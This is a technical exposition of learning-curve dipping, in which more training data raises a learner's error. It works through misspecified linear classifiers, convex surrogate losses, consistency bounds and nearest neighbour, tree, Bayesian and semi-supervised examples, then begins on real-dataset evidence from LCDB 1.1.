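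If the square bracket is negative, the expected error for large n is below its limit and rises towards it, so the learner dips. If the bracket is positive, the expected error falls towards its limit once n is large, even if that limit is well above the best error in the class. When t_s minimises R, the slope R′(t_s) is zero and R″(t_s) cannot be negative, so the bracket cannot be negative either. This agrees with the earlier argument that a learner that converges to the best-in-class classifier cannot dip.

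The term with b matters when small samples shift the fit systematically to one side. If that side has lower error, classifiers fitted to small samples do better than the limit. The term with v concerns scatter in both directions. Where the error curve bends upwards, scatter raises the average error, because a deviation to the bad side raises the error more than an equal deviation to the good side lowers it. Scatter lowers the average error where the curve bends downwards. This happens, for instance, once a cut-off has passed most of a cluster, because moving it further can mislabel only the few examples that remain, while moving it back recovers many.

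The approximation requires R to have two continuous derivatives near t_s, the bias and variance to shrink like 1/n, and the chance of a fit far from t_s to shrink faster than 1/n. It is not useful for the one-weight problem, where the error is the same for every negative w, so both derivatives are zero there and the curve approaches its limit much faster than 1/n. With several parameters, the slope becomes a gradient, and R″v/2 becomes half the trace of the product of the second-derivative matrix and the covariance matrix.

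We can see the different cases by replacing the three points of the separable problem with Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and moving the distant one closer, to 3 or 10. The label −1 cluster is still at 0, and 80% of the other class is still around 1. Each class supplies m training examples. With one feature and equal class sizes, the least squares cut-off is halfway between the two class averages, as it is for the nearest mean classifier, so its bias is zero and only the scatter term remains. The third row of the table shows the split class from the start of this section, with its clusters at −1 and 1, the other class at 0, and a standard deviation of 0.2.

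| Problem | Limit cut-off | R″v/2 | Error at m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 100 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant cluster at 3 | 0.7 | +0.11 | 0.253 | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Distant cluster at 10 | 1.4 | −0.55 | 0.269 | 0.289 | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.317 |
| Split class, 60% and 40% | 0.1 | +0.29 | 0.256 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.354 |

In this table, v is the variance multiplied by m, so dividing the third column by m gives the correction to the limit. When the distant cluster is at 3 and each class has ten examples, the formula gives 0.150 + 0.011 = 0.161, close to the directly calculated 0.160.

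That first problem is also misspecified, and the learner minimises the squared loss rather than the error shown in the table. It converges to a cut-off of 0.7, although the best cut-off is at about 0.56, with an error of 0.141. Yet its error falls at every step in the table. The cut-off of 0.7 is still short of the centre of the main positive cluster, in a region where the error curve bends upwards. With small samples, the fitted cut-offs vary too widely for the better cut-offs nearby to give a lower error overall.

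Moving the distant cluster to 10 pushes the limit cut-off to 1.4, past the centre of the main positive cluster. The error curve now bends downwards, and the distant examples also make the cut-off vary much more from one sample to the next. Expected error is lowest, at 0.26, with two examples per class, and rises as more are added.

The split class dips even though its bracket is positive. Its error rises from 0.256 to about 0.367, then falls to 0.354, and the expansion predicts this fall for large samples. But with one example per class, the cut-off is usually too far from its limit of 0.1 for the expansion to be accurate, and the later fall is much too small to bring the error back to 0.256.

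## How large can the damage be, and does the choice of loss matter?

The largest limit error so far was 0.80, on a problem where 0.20 was possible, and most of the examples used the squared loss. But for linear classifiers, every convex surrogate loss has problems on which the limit error is close to 1 even though some linear classifier makes almost no mistakes. A useful guarantee exists only if nearly all examples lie at some distance from the good classifier's boundary. In that case, the hinge loss does about as well as any convex loss can.

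### Every convex loss can get the direction wrong

Ben-David and colleagues consider the linear classifier that minimizes surrogate risk under a loss φ. They define the misclassification error guarantee, EG(φ, v), as the highest error this classifier can have across all distributions on which some linear classifier has an error of at most v. They prove that EG(φ, v) equals 1 for every convex φ and every v above zero.

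Their proof needs one feature and four points:

| x | Label | Share of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | +1 | v/2 |
| −M | −1 | (1 − v)/2 |
| M | +1 | (1 − v)/2 |
| 1 | −1 | v/2 |

M is a small distance. Predicting the sign of x is wrong only at the two outer points, so its error is v. Reversing the sign of both x and the label leaves the distribution unchanged, and because the surrogate risk is convex, some minimiser therefore has no constant term. That leaves f(x) = wx, with a margin of Mw on the common examples and −w on the rare ones. The surrogate risk and its slope at w = 0 are

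$$S(w) = (1-v)\,\varphi(Mw) + v\,\varphi(-w), \qquad S'(0) = \varphi'(0)\,\big[(1-v)M - v\big]$$

The usual losses all have a negative φ′(0). If M is below v/(1 − v), the square bracket is negative too, so the slope at zero is positive. A convex function with a positive slope at zero has its minimum to the left of zero, so the limit classifier has a negative w and mislabels all the common examples.

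With v = 0.1, the threshold for M is 0.111. At M = 0.05, the best error is 0.1 and the limit error is 0.9. Shrinking v and M together brings the best error towards 0 and the limit error towards 1. EG(φ, v) covers every distribution whose best error is at most v, so it equals 1 even when v is large.

Under the hinge loss, a classifier that makes more errors can have a lower risk. Giving the common examples a margin of 1 requires w = 20. The rare examples then have a margin of −20 and a loss of 21 each, so the risk is 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. With w = −1, the rare examples have no loss and each common one has a loss of 1.05, so the risk is 0.945. This classifier misclassifies nine times as many examples, but the loss on each is much smaller.

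The slope argument also applies to a training set, where S′(0) is φ′(0) times the average of yx. For a learner with one weight and no constant, the fitted weight therefore has the same sign as the sum of yx, whatever the loss. In the earlier one-weight problem, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses would give exactly the same expected errors as least squares, because they would change the size of w but not its sign.

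All this concerns the limit, and a bad limit alone does not make a dip, as the problem with the distant cluster at 3 showed. On the four points, let P be the probability that n training examples give a positive w. Ignoring ties, the expected error is

$$e(n) = (1-v) - (1-2v)\,P$$

When v is below one half, the limit classifier is the worse of the two possible ones, so the expected error is below its limit whenever w has any chance of being positive. The curve therefore always dips, but the dip is deep only if small samples usually miss the rare points. With v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, the expected error is 0.18 after one example and 0.43 after five, and it approaches 0.90. With v = 0.01 and M = 0.005, it starts at 0.02 and approaches 0.99. With v = 0.4 and M = 0.5, it only goes from 0.48 to 0.60, because the "rare" points make up two examples in five. On problems where the limit classifier is bad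 but not the worst available, small samples that often contain the troublesome points may do no better than the limit, and the curve may not dip at all.

### A margin limits the damage

The reversal depends on the common examples lying much closer to the boundary than the rare ones. Ben-David and colleagues therefore scale the features so that every example is within distance 1 of the origin, and assume that some linear function f, with a weight vector of length at most B, gives all but a fraction v of the examples a margin y·f(x) of at least 1. Those examples are then at least 1/B from the boundary, so 1/B is the margin measured as a distance.

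On the four points, f(x) = x/M meets this condition with B = 1/M, and the reversal occurs when v is above 1/(B + 1). From that threshold upwards, the worst-case error is still 1 for every convex loss. (At the threshold itself this relies on counting an output of exactly zero as a mistake.) Below it, the hinge loss has a guarantee with a short proof. Suppose the outputs of f lie between −B and B. An example with a margin of at least 1 has no hinge loss, and any other has at most B + 1, so the hinge risk of f is at most (B + 1)v. The minimiser's risk is no higher. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the minimiser's error cannot exceed its risk:

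$$\text{limit error} \le (B+1)\,v$$

The hinge loss can do nearly as badly as the proof allows. Suppose B = 200 and v = 0.0001, with 98.99% of the examples at x = 0.005 with label +1, 1% at x = −0.005 with label −1, and the remaining 0.01% at x = −1 with label +1. The function 200x is wrong only on the last group, but its loss there is 201, for a risk of 0.0201. The constant function 1 has a loss of 2 on the 1% group and none elsewhere, for a risk of 0.0200. So the hinge learner labels everything +1, with an error of 0.01, a hundred times the lowest error in the class. Using distributions of this kind, Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss has a worst-case error below (B + 1)v/2, or one half if that is smaller. The hinge loss is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible.

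The other losses have wider ranges, shown in the table for the same B and v. The lower bounds and the hinge loss's upper bound come from Ben-David and colleagues. The remaining upper bounds come from an extension of the hinge argument that is not taken from the paper. Each is found by multiplying f by the constant k that minimizes its surrogate risk, then dividing that risk by φ(0), the smallest possible loss on a misclassified example.

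| Loss | Worst-case limit error is at least | And at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Logistic | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| Squared hinge | 0.031 | 0.81 |
| Exponential | 0.125 | 0.99 |

The lower bound for the squared hinge loss is v(B − 1)²/128, which grows with the square of B. The ordinary squared loss has the same bound here, while the bound for the exponential loss grows exponentially in B. The value 0.125 is only the limit of the proof technique. The hinge loss is therefore better in the worst case than these losses.

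It is less clear how bad the logistic loss can be. Its lower bound, 0.0024, is weaker than the one that holds for every convex loss, and Ben-David and colleagues take its linear growth in B as a sign that the logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss. But a low lower bound does not show that a loss is good, because there may be worse examples that nobody has found yet. On the figures above, the logistic loss's worst case could still be seven times as high as the hinge loss's.

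More data do not improve these guarantees much. For a hinge learner trained on n examples, Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected error by 2(B + 1)v plus a term of order B²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. They also observe that faster estimation might partly offset the squared loss's disadvantage. In high dimensions it does not, because the squared loss's estimation error is also at least of order B²/n.

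### Why the hinge loss is sometimes said to be safe

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* concludes that, without correct specification, hinge losses are the only surrogates that guarantee convergence to the best classifier in a restricted class. This seems to contradict the results above, but the basic restriction in that paper is on which regions of the feature space a classifier may label +1. Within those regions the function can take values of any size, whereas a linear function's output must grow in proportion to distance from the decision boundary.

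On the four points, a function that outputs 1 at M, −1 at −M, and almost 0 at the outer points still assigns the label +1 to everything to the right of zero. Its hinge risk is about 0.1, the same as its error. The rare mistakes no longer incur a large loss, so minimising the hinge loss gives the correct boundary.

The hinge loss is special in this setting because it also weights mistakes in different places correctly. Where the probability of label +1 is η, choosing the less likely label raises the error by |2η − 1|. The smallest possible increase in hinge loss from that choice is also |2η − 1|, but the smallest increase in squared loss is (2η − 1)². Suppose a classifier can choose the likelier label in only one of two regions, one with 30% of the examples and η = 0.8, the other with 50% and η = 0.7. Getting the first region wrong adds 0.18 to the error and getting the second wrong adds 0.20,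 so the classifier should get the first wrong. The corresponding increases in squared loss are 0.108 and 0.080, so a learner that minimizes squared loss gets the second wrong instead.

The same work examines how further restrictions on the form of the function can undo the hinge loss's guarantee. Requiring the function to be linear is one restriction that undoes it, as the four points show.

### Random label noise is enough

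Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, obtained the same kind of failure by flipping labels at random instead of placing the rare points by hand. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones, and many versions, including AdaBoost, do this by reducing a convex loss step by step. Long and Servedio consider smooth convex losses that never rise with the margin, slope downwards at a margin of zero and approach zero for large margins. The exponential and logistic losses both meet these conditions.

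The sample has two features and four examples, all with label +1: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), with γ small. The linear function x₁ labels all four correctly. Random noise then flips each label with some fixed probability below one half. For any such loss and any such noise rate, however low, there is a γ for which minimising the loss produces a classifier that mislabels the two examples at (γ, −γ), half of the sample.

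With the logistic loss, 20% noise and γ = 0.01, the fitted weights are about 1.4 and 13.7. The first weight cannot grow much beyond 1.4 because the example at (1, 0) has the label −1 one time in five, and a large weight would greatly increase the loss on those cases. At 1.4 it hardly affects the other three examples, whose first feature is only 0.01. Their predicted labels therefore depend mostly on the second weight, which the example at (0.01, 0.05) pulls up more strongly than the other two pull it down. Those two have a margin of −0.12.

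This problem also dips, although Long and Servedio did not study learning curves. If a learner starts from zero weights and sees one example, its weight vector ends up pointing along that example, or directly away from it if the label is −1. Its error, averaged over the possible examples, is 0.41 on new examples with the same label noise. The error approaches 0.50 as the training set grows without bound, whereas a perfect separator of the clean data would have an error of 0.20. Long and Servedio also proved that neither of two common precautions, stopping the boosting early and capping the total size of the weights, prevents the failure.

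The unhinged loss, 1 − m, was meant to avoid this. It goes below zero for large margins, and van Rooyen and colleagues proved in 2015 that, with a cap on the length of the weight vector, random label noise does not change the classifier it yields. But Long and Servedio (2021) showed in *The perils of being unhinged* that this classifier can be just as bad without any noise. All their examples again have label +1, with half at (γ, −2γ), a quarter at (1, 0) and a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)). Minimising the unhinged loss makes the weight vector point towards the average example, as a nearest mean classifier would. With γ = 0.05 the average is about (0.29, 0.20), and a weight vector in that direction mislabels the half of the data at (0.05, −0.10).

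So a convex loss with a negative slope at zero can fail on perfectly separable data even if it never penalises a large correct margin. The squared loss also failed on separable data in the three-point problem. Long and Servedio add that others have found the unhinged loss reasonably accurate on natural data, so a bad worst case need not be typical.

An adversary can do damage with much less noise. Long and Servedio's *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* considers an adversary who replaces a small fraction of the training examples with arbitrary ones. If the clean data have a margin of γ, replacing a fraction 16εγ prevents any learner that minimises a convex proxy from reliably reaching an error of ε. The proof again uses the slope at zero. The adversary's points are far out, so they pull harder on one weight than the clean examples near the boundary do. Long and Servedio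 also give an efficient algorithm, not based on a convex loss, that tolerates more noise by a factor of order √log(1/γ). It returns a vote over many linear classifiers rather than a single one, and they describe the improvement as "not large".

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) noted that the evidence then available did not show whether robustness to label noise depended on the loss, the algorithm or the combination. In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson attributed the failures under label noise to the linear model. They first extended the negative result to losses that treat the two labels differently. They then gave a boosting algorithm that uses the same losses but can also build other models, such as decision trees and nearest neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails with linear models but learns the Bayes classifier at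 any noise level with the other models.

The result is sound but narrower than it may appear. The sample has only three distinct points, which a tree can separate and label one by one, and the analysis assumes training on the whole domain, so it does not address how well such models generalise. The 2022 version of the work warns against blaming the model alone, while the abstract of the later version, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, says that losses and algorithms are not to blame. The earlier position seems right, because the failure needs both a mismatched loss and a misspecified model class.

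### Newer bounds measure the gap

Calibration theory compares a classifier with the best of all functions, which is of little help for a class that cannot get near that function. In 2022 Awasthi and colleagues began to publish H-consistency bounds, which compare it with the best member of its own hypothesis class H. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, give the general form. With R and R_φ again the error and the surrogate risk, and R*(H) and R*_φ(H) their lowest values within the class, every h in H satisfies

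$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M_{01}(H) \le \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h) - R_\varphi^*(H) + M_\varphi(H)\big)$$

Γ is a concave function that depends on the loss and the class. The new terms are M₀₁ and M_φ, the minimizability gaps for the error and the surrogate loss. M_φ is the lowest surrogate risk of any single function in the class, minus the average over x of the lowest expected surrogate loss that the class contains at each x. This average can be lower than the risk of any single function because the best function may differ from one x to another.

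For the limit classifier, R_φ(h) equals R*_φ(H), so only the gap remains on the right side of the bound. With the hinge loss on the four points, v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, a separate linear function at each point could bring the loss to zero. The best single function has a risk of 0.945, so the gap is 0.945. M₀₁ is 0.1, the same as the lowest error in the class, and Γ can be taken as Γ(t) = t. The limit error is therefore at most 0.945, and its actual value is 0.9.

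If the weights are unlimited, a linear function with a constant term can take any value at any single x. The minimizability gap then equals the older approximation term, which is the difference between the lowest surrogate risk in the class and the lowest over all functions, so the new bound is no better than the old one. Limiting the weights shrinks the gap but may not improve the bound. If we require |w| ≤ 1 and drop the constant term, the gap on the four points falls from 0.945 to 0.09. But the class can now reach an output of only 0.05 at the common points, so a wrong sign there may raise the hinge loss by as little as 0.05. Γ must therefore multiply by 20, and 20 × 0.09 is more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

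Mao and colleagues' main result is that, near zero, Γ grows like a square root for smooth losses such as the logistic and exponential, and linearly for piecewise linear losses such as the hinge. Ignoring constants, and with no minimizability gap, a surrogate risk within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees an excess error of at most about 0.01 for the smooth losses and 0.0001 for the piecewise linear ones. The growth rate affects how quickly more data eliminate the removable part of the error. Since this rate is the same for all the common smooth losses, Mao and colleagues conclude that the minimizability gaps are the main remaining difference between them.

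The gaps vanish when the class contains all functions. *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024) says they also vanish in realizable problems, which roughly means that the class contains a perfect solution. That solution has to be perfect under the surrogate loss. In the separable three-point problem, a straight boundary makes no mistakes, but the gap for the squared loss is still 0.834.

Two works from the past year refine these bounds, but both keep the term for the difference between the best single function and the best choice at each point. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a thesis on H-consistency, combines the bounds with standard estimates of sampling error to bound the error of a classifier trained on a finite sample. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs smooth losses with the proportional rate of the hinge loss, which removes a disadvantage of smooth losses.

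No sharper analysis could remove that term for every distribution, because for any convex loss a linear learner minimises, the four points can be arranged so that its limit error is close to 1 while the best error is close to 0. With a better bound, we can judge more accurately how much a particular problem is at risk, but lowering the limit error itself requires a different hypothesis class, a non-convex loss, or different data.

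## Which learners dip besides linear classifiers?

Maximum likelihood, Bayesian, decision tree and nearest neighbour learners can all dip, and each has an example small enough to check by hand. Some published cases are dips in the strict sense, but others are rising error curves whose limit nobody has established. Cases from active, transfer and semi-supervised learning are at most analogous, because the added examples are not independent labelled draws from the target problem.

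### Choosing between two probabilities

Viering and Loog count a lemma by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi as an early example of dipping. The lemma concerns a learner that chooses between two fixed estimates of the probability of label +1, 0.45 and 0.95, each applied to every example. The learner picks the estimate under which the training labels are more probable. It then predicts the more likely label under that estimate, which is −1 everywhere for 0.45 and +1 everywhere for 0.95.

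In the lemma's distribution, 5/9 of examples have label +1. The estimate 0.95 therefore gives an error of 4/9 (about 0.444), and 0.45 gives 5/9 (about 0.556). A single binary feature could reduce the error to 1/3, but neither estimate uses it.

Each +1 in the training set multiplies the likelihood of 0.95 relative to 0.45 by about 2.1 (0.95/0.45), and each −1 divides it by 11 (0.55/0.05). The learner therefore chooses 0.95 only if at least about 76% of the labels are positive. The true share is 56%, so with enough data the learner almost always chooses 0.45, the worse of its two options.

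The lemma covers only this limit, but the rest of the curve is easy to calculate. If B is the probability that the sample favours 0.95, the expected error is 5/9 − B/9. This is below 5/9 at every finite sample size, so the learner dips. The table also gives the curve for a Bayesian learner, discussed below.

| Training examples | Expected error, maximum likelihood | Expected error, Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- |
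| 0 | no estimate | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 0.537 | 0.491 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| limit | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The maximum likelihood error drops at five examples because four positive labels out of five are enough to select 0.95, but three out of four are not.

This example meets both usual conditions for dipping, since the true probabilities are outside the class and the learner maximises likelihood while the curve shows error. If we add a third estimate, 5/9, to the class, the learner approaches it instead, predicts +1 and reaches an error of 4/9. The class is still misspecified, because the true probability varies with the feature, but the classifier the learner approaches is now as good as any in the class.

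A Bayesian learner averages the two estimates instead of choosing one, weighting each by its probability given the data. If it starts with equal weights, its average before seeing any data is 0.70, so it predicts +1 and already has the lowest error in the class. With more data, nearly all the weight moves to 0.45 and the error rises to 0.556. Bayesian classification can therefore dip for the same reason as maximum likelihood.

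In the best-known result on misspecified Bayesian classification, Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that, on some problems, a Bayesian classifier's error stays above the lowest achievable error by a fixed amount, however much data it has. Their theorem does not establish a dip, because it leaves open whether the expected error is lower at some finite training-set size than in the limit.

Viering and Loog describe a regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen in which half of the examples follow a model in the learner's class and the rest sit at one fixed location without noise. The squared risk of Bayesian linear regression rises to a broad peak and then recovers, so this is not a dip.

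Bayesian curves can also start at their best value without dipping. In Viering and Loog's example, a learner estimates the probability of heads for a fair coin, starting from a uniform prior. With no data it predicts one half, which is correct. After one flip it predicts either 1/3 or 2/3, and its expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752. More flips bring the loss back towards 0.693.

### Decision trees and parity

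A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time and assigns a label to each final group. In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) studied C4.5, a widely used program for growing such trees, on datasets from the public UCI repository. They modelled its error as a power law that falls as the training set grows.

Viering and Loog report that Frey and Fisher also tried C4.5 on artificial data with binary features, where the label depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. The test error rose with the number of training examples. Frey and Fisher attributed this to C4.5's greedy search, which chooses each split by how well it separates the labels at that step. No feature is informative on these data until the tree has split on all the others, so the early splits follow chance patterns in the sample.

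A tree with one leaf for every combination of feature values represents parity exactly, so the hypothesis class is not the obstacle. A learner that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label will find this tree once it has seen all the combinations. Its error then goes to zero, so it cannot dip.

A tree learner with a stopping rule can dip, though. Suppose the label depends on whether two binary features match, all four combinations of the features are equally common, and the learner splits only if doing so reduces its uncertainty about the label by at least 0.1 bits. Three training examples have a 37.5% chance of showing three different combinations. The learner then splits twice and gets only the fourth combination wrong, for an error of 0.25. Any other sample of three gives an error of 0.5, so the expected error is 0.406. In a large sample, neither feature separates the labels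 by itself, so the learner never makes the first split and its error approaches 0.5. The greedy search keeps the learner from finding a good tree even though its class contains one, which has the same effect as a misspecified class.

The C4.5 result on parity is unverified as a dip, because a rise in error over a limited range of training sizes is not enough to establish one, and the way the test examples are chosen could also produce a rise. Whether C4.5 dips on parity depends on its stopping and pruning rules. To see how the test set matters, suppose a leaf leaves three features undetermined, so that it covers eight combinations, four with each label. If one of them is in the training set, the tree gives its label to the whole leaf and gets four of the other seven wrong. In a leaf that leaves two features undetermined, it gets two of the other three wrong, and in a leaf that leaves one,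 it gets the only other combination wrong. So if the test set excludes every combination used in training, the error can rise as the leaves shrink. On new examples drawn from the full distribution, the error in each of these leaves is exactly one half.

The evidence for C4.5 on real data is weaker still. Brumen, Rozman and colleagues fitted simple formulas to C4.5's error on 121 public datasets in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm* (2014). Viering and Loog note that one of the curves seems to rise and that 34 others did not fit the formulas well. But a poor fit can have many causes besides rising error.

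### Nearest neighbours

Nearest neighbour methods can also dip, although misspecification in the usual sense does not apply to them. They store the training examples rather than choosing from a fixed set of lines or curves, so they can represent finer patterns as the number of examples grows.

Ting, Washio and colleagues, in *Defying the gravity of learning curve*, give theoretical and experimental evidence that nearest neighbour anomaly detectors do not follow the usual rule that more data is better. The simplest such detector scores a new example by its distance to the closest training example, and a large distance suggests an anomaly. The usual performance measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

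Anomalies in the training data can make the AUC fall. Suppose 99% of the examples are normal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the remaining 1% are anomalies packed into an interval of length 0.001 near 10. The detector receives no labels. A small training set usually contains no anomalies, so new ones are far from every stored example and get high scores. Once the training set includes an anomaly, new anomalies are within 0.001 of it and get very low scores. The expected AUC is 0.99 with one training example, about 0.90 with ten and about 0.40 with a hundred. With unlimited data it approaches 0.09, because the anomalies are about ten times as densely packed as the normal examples.

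This dip in AUC comes from a mismatch: the detector ranks places by how sparse the data are there, but the anomalies in this problem are not in the sparse places. A larger training set makes that ranking more accurate, which lowers the AUC. Training only on normal examples would keep the AUC at 1. Viering and Loog also attribute the result of Ting and colleagues to a mismatch, since the nearest neighbour method does not optimise AUC. The same mismatch can affect ordinary classification with labels, and they cite nearest neighbour curves by Hess and Wei in which AUC deteriorates.

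The nearest neighbour classifier can even dip in plain error. Suppose 90% of examples are at one location and always have label +1, while the other 10% are at a second location and have label +1 only 60% of the time. The classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, choosing at random if several are equally close. Its expected error is

$$e(n) = 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.1^n + 0.1 \times \big(0.48 - 0.08 \times 0.9^n\big)$$

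The first term covers new examples at the common location when the training set has none from there. The second covers new examples at the noisy location. There, the classifier is wrong 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time if it copies a label from the same location, but only 40% of the time if it has to copy a +1 from the other location.

The expected error is 0.077 with one training example and 0.0425 with three. It then rises to 0.045 with ten and approaches 0.048. With more data, the classifier more often finds a neighbour at the noisy location and copies its label, which is often wrong.

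The training examples here are independent and correctly recorded, and the curve measures error, so this is a dip by the strict definition. The classifier uses no surrogate loss and can represent the best rule, which is to predict +1 everywhere. It dips because it bases each prediction on only one example, however many it has. The dip disappears if the classifier takes a majority vote among k neighbours and k grows with the training set size n, but more slowly than n. Its error then approaches the Bayes error, which is 0.04 on this problem.

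### Noise that changes over time

Viering and Loog also describe an example that Meng and Xie constructed, in which least squares dips on a time series. The model for the series is adequate, but the noise distribution changes at every time step. Fitting by maximum likelihood instead of least squares removes the rise in error.

A simpler series shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to estimate a constant from a sequence of measurements whose noise variance starts at 1 and doubles with each measurement. Least squares takes the plain average. If the noise is Gaussian with known variances, maximum likelihood weights each measurement by one over its variance.

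| Measurements | Expected squared error of the plain average | Expected squared error of the weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 0.50 |

The plain average is best with two measurements, and its error then grows without bound. Each later measurement improves the weighted average, but the plain average gives these measurements far too much influence.

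Least squares models the underlying constant correctly, but its weighting of the data is mismatched. The result looks like a dip and has a related cause. It is only analogous, though, because the source of the data changes as n grows, whereas the definition of dipping requires independent draws from one fixed distribution.

### Active learning

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples from an unlabelled pool to have labelled, and its learning curve plots error against the number of labels. According to Loog and Viering, researchers regularly report that the error is lowest before the whole pool has been labelled.

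The three-point problem from earlier can produce such a curve. In a pool of 1,000 examples with the same proportions, 500 are at x = 0, 400 at x = 1 and 100 at x = 20. The learner fits a line by least squares, starts with one labeled example at 0 and one at 1, and then always requests the label of the example closest to its boundary. It labels all the examples at 0 and 1 first, and the line 2x − 1 fits them perfectly. The error stays at zero for the first 905 labels, which include five of the distant examples. The sixth distant example makes the output at x = 1 negative, and the error jumps to 0.40.

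When every example has its label, the active learner has the same training set as an ordinary learner given the whole pool. If its error rises at the end of the curve, a chosen subset was better than the full set. Such a rise is analogous to a dip and may sometimes be a sign of one, but it does not show that an ordinary learner would have done better with fewer randomly chosen examples. The ordinary learner does dip in the three-point problem, but in general its error could fall with every added example and still end above the error from a well-chosen subset. Loog and Viering suggest that the active learner may do better because its way of choosing examples fits the evaluation measure more closely.

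*Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2012) presents a method that exploits the difference between a surrogate loss and the error. Once the method has established the best sign at some point, it stops refining the value there and requests labels elsewhere. This idea would leave the line 2x − 1 unchanged in the three-point problem, because the line already has the right sign at x = 20. But the paper's main guarantees do not apply to that problem, because they assume that the class is not misspecified.

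### Data from another source

Transfer learning uses data from one problem, the source, to help with another, the target. Negative transfer occurs when the source data make the learner worse on the target. Loog and Viering say it can be interpreted as dipping, with the mismatch coming from training on both problems and testing only on the target.

The same 1,000 examples can illustrate this. Suppose the 900 examples at 0 and 1 are the target data and those at 20 come from a different source. The target error is zero with up to five source examples and 400/900, or 0.44, with six or more. Both sets follow the same labelling rule, so the harm depends on misspecification. If the class contained a function that matched the labels at all three points, least squares would find it and the source data would do no harm.

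Negative transfer can also occur without misspecification or a surrogate loss. If the source data attach opposite labels to the same descriptions and outnumber the target data, a learner that minimises its mistakes on the combined data will follow the source. The problem then lies in the data, and even a perfect search through an unrestricted class would not help. Negative transfer is therefore analogous to dipping but shares only some of its causes.

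### Unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning combines labelled examples with unlabelled ones, which are usually cheaper. Cozman and Cohen warned in 2002 that unlabelled data can make generative classifiers worse. A generative classifier models how the features are distributed within each class and predicts the class under which a new example is more probable. Unlabelled examples help it fit the overall distribution of the features, but if the model is wrong, the parameters that best fit that distribution may not be the ones that best separate the classes.

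Suppose half of the examples are at 0 with label −1, 40% are at 1 with label +1 and 10% are at 4 with label +1. The classifier models each class as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, treats the classes as equally common and estimates only their averages. With unlimited labelled data, its estimates are 0 and 1.6, so it places the boundary halfway between them, at 0.8, and classifies every example correctly. With 50 labelled examples from each class, the expected error is below 0.01.

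Suppose we keep those 100 labelled examples and add unlabelled ones without limit. The fit depends more and more on where the examples lie and less on their labels. Two narrow Gaussians fit the three locations best if one covers both 0 and 1 and the other sits at 4. Their means approach 0.44 and 4, and the boundary moves to about 2.2. The classifier then mislabels everything at x = 1, and its error rises from under 0.01 to 0.40.

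Both conditions for dipping hold in this example, since the model cannot represent a class with two separate clusters, and training maximises likelihood while we measure error. But the added examples are unlabelled, and with enough labelled ones the same classifier would make no mistakes. So this is a close analogue of a dip, with the same mechanism.

Unlabelled data can also do harm without this mechanism. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, studied a least squares classifier that uses unlabelled examples to better estimate how the features vary together, but estimates the difference between the class averages from labelled examples alone. When there are fewer examples than features, adding unlabelled examples raises its error more steeply than adding labelled ones, and the error falls more slowly after the peak. Labelled examples offset part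 of the rise because they also improve the estimated averages.

Krijthe and Loog then simulated an unlimited supply of unlabelled data for two Gaussian classes to see whether enough of it would eventually bring the error below that of the classifier trained only on the labelled examples. The unlabelled data generally helped over a wider range of labelled set sizes when the classes were close together, but the result was typically worse than using no unlabelled data when the classes were far apart.

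In those simulations, unlimited labelled data would lead the classifier to the Bayes boundary, so an ordinary learning curve could not dip. The error can still end above its starting point because the number of labelled examples is fixed, and unlabelled data cannot remove the noise in the estimated averages. Krijthe and Loog also ran the classifier on eight benchmark datasets, starting with about half as many labelled examples as features. On most datasets, more unlabelled data seemed unlikely ever to bring the error below its starting level, although they caution that a few more labelled examples might reverse this.

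## How often do real datasets show a dip?

On a benchmark of 72 real datasets, 5 to 6% of learning curves end significantly above their lowest point, and one unusual classifier produces more than a third of these rises. The figures come from *LCDB 1.1*, the database of learning curves that Cheng Yan, Felix Mohr and Tom Viering presented in 2025. They show that more data can raise error on real datasets as well as in constructed examples, but not that the rises are permanent or that surrogate losses cause them.

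### The curves and the test

The database covers 32 learners and 265 classification datasets from OpenML, a public repository. All of the datasets are tabular, and 200 of them have fewer than 10,000 examples. Yan and colleagues focus on the 72 datasets in CC-18, a benchmark whose curators left out problems that were too easy.

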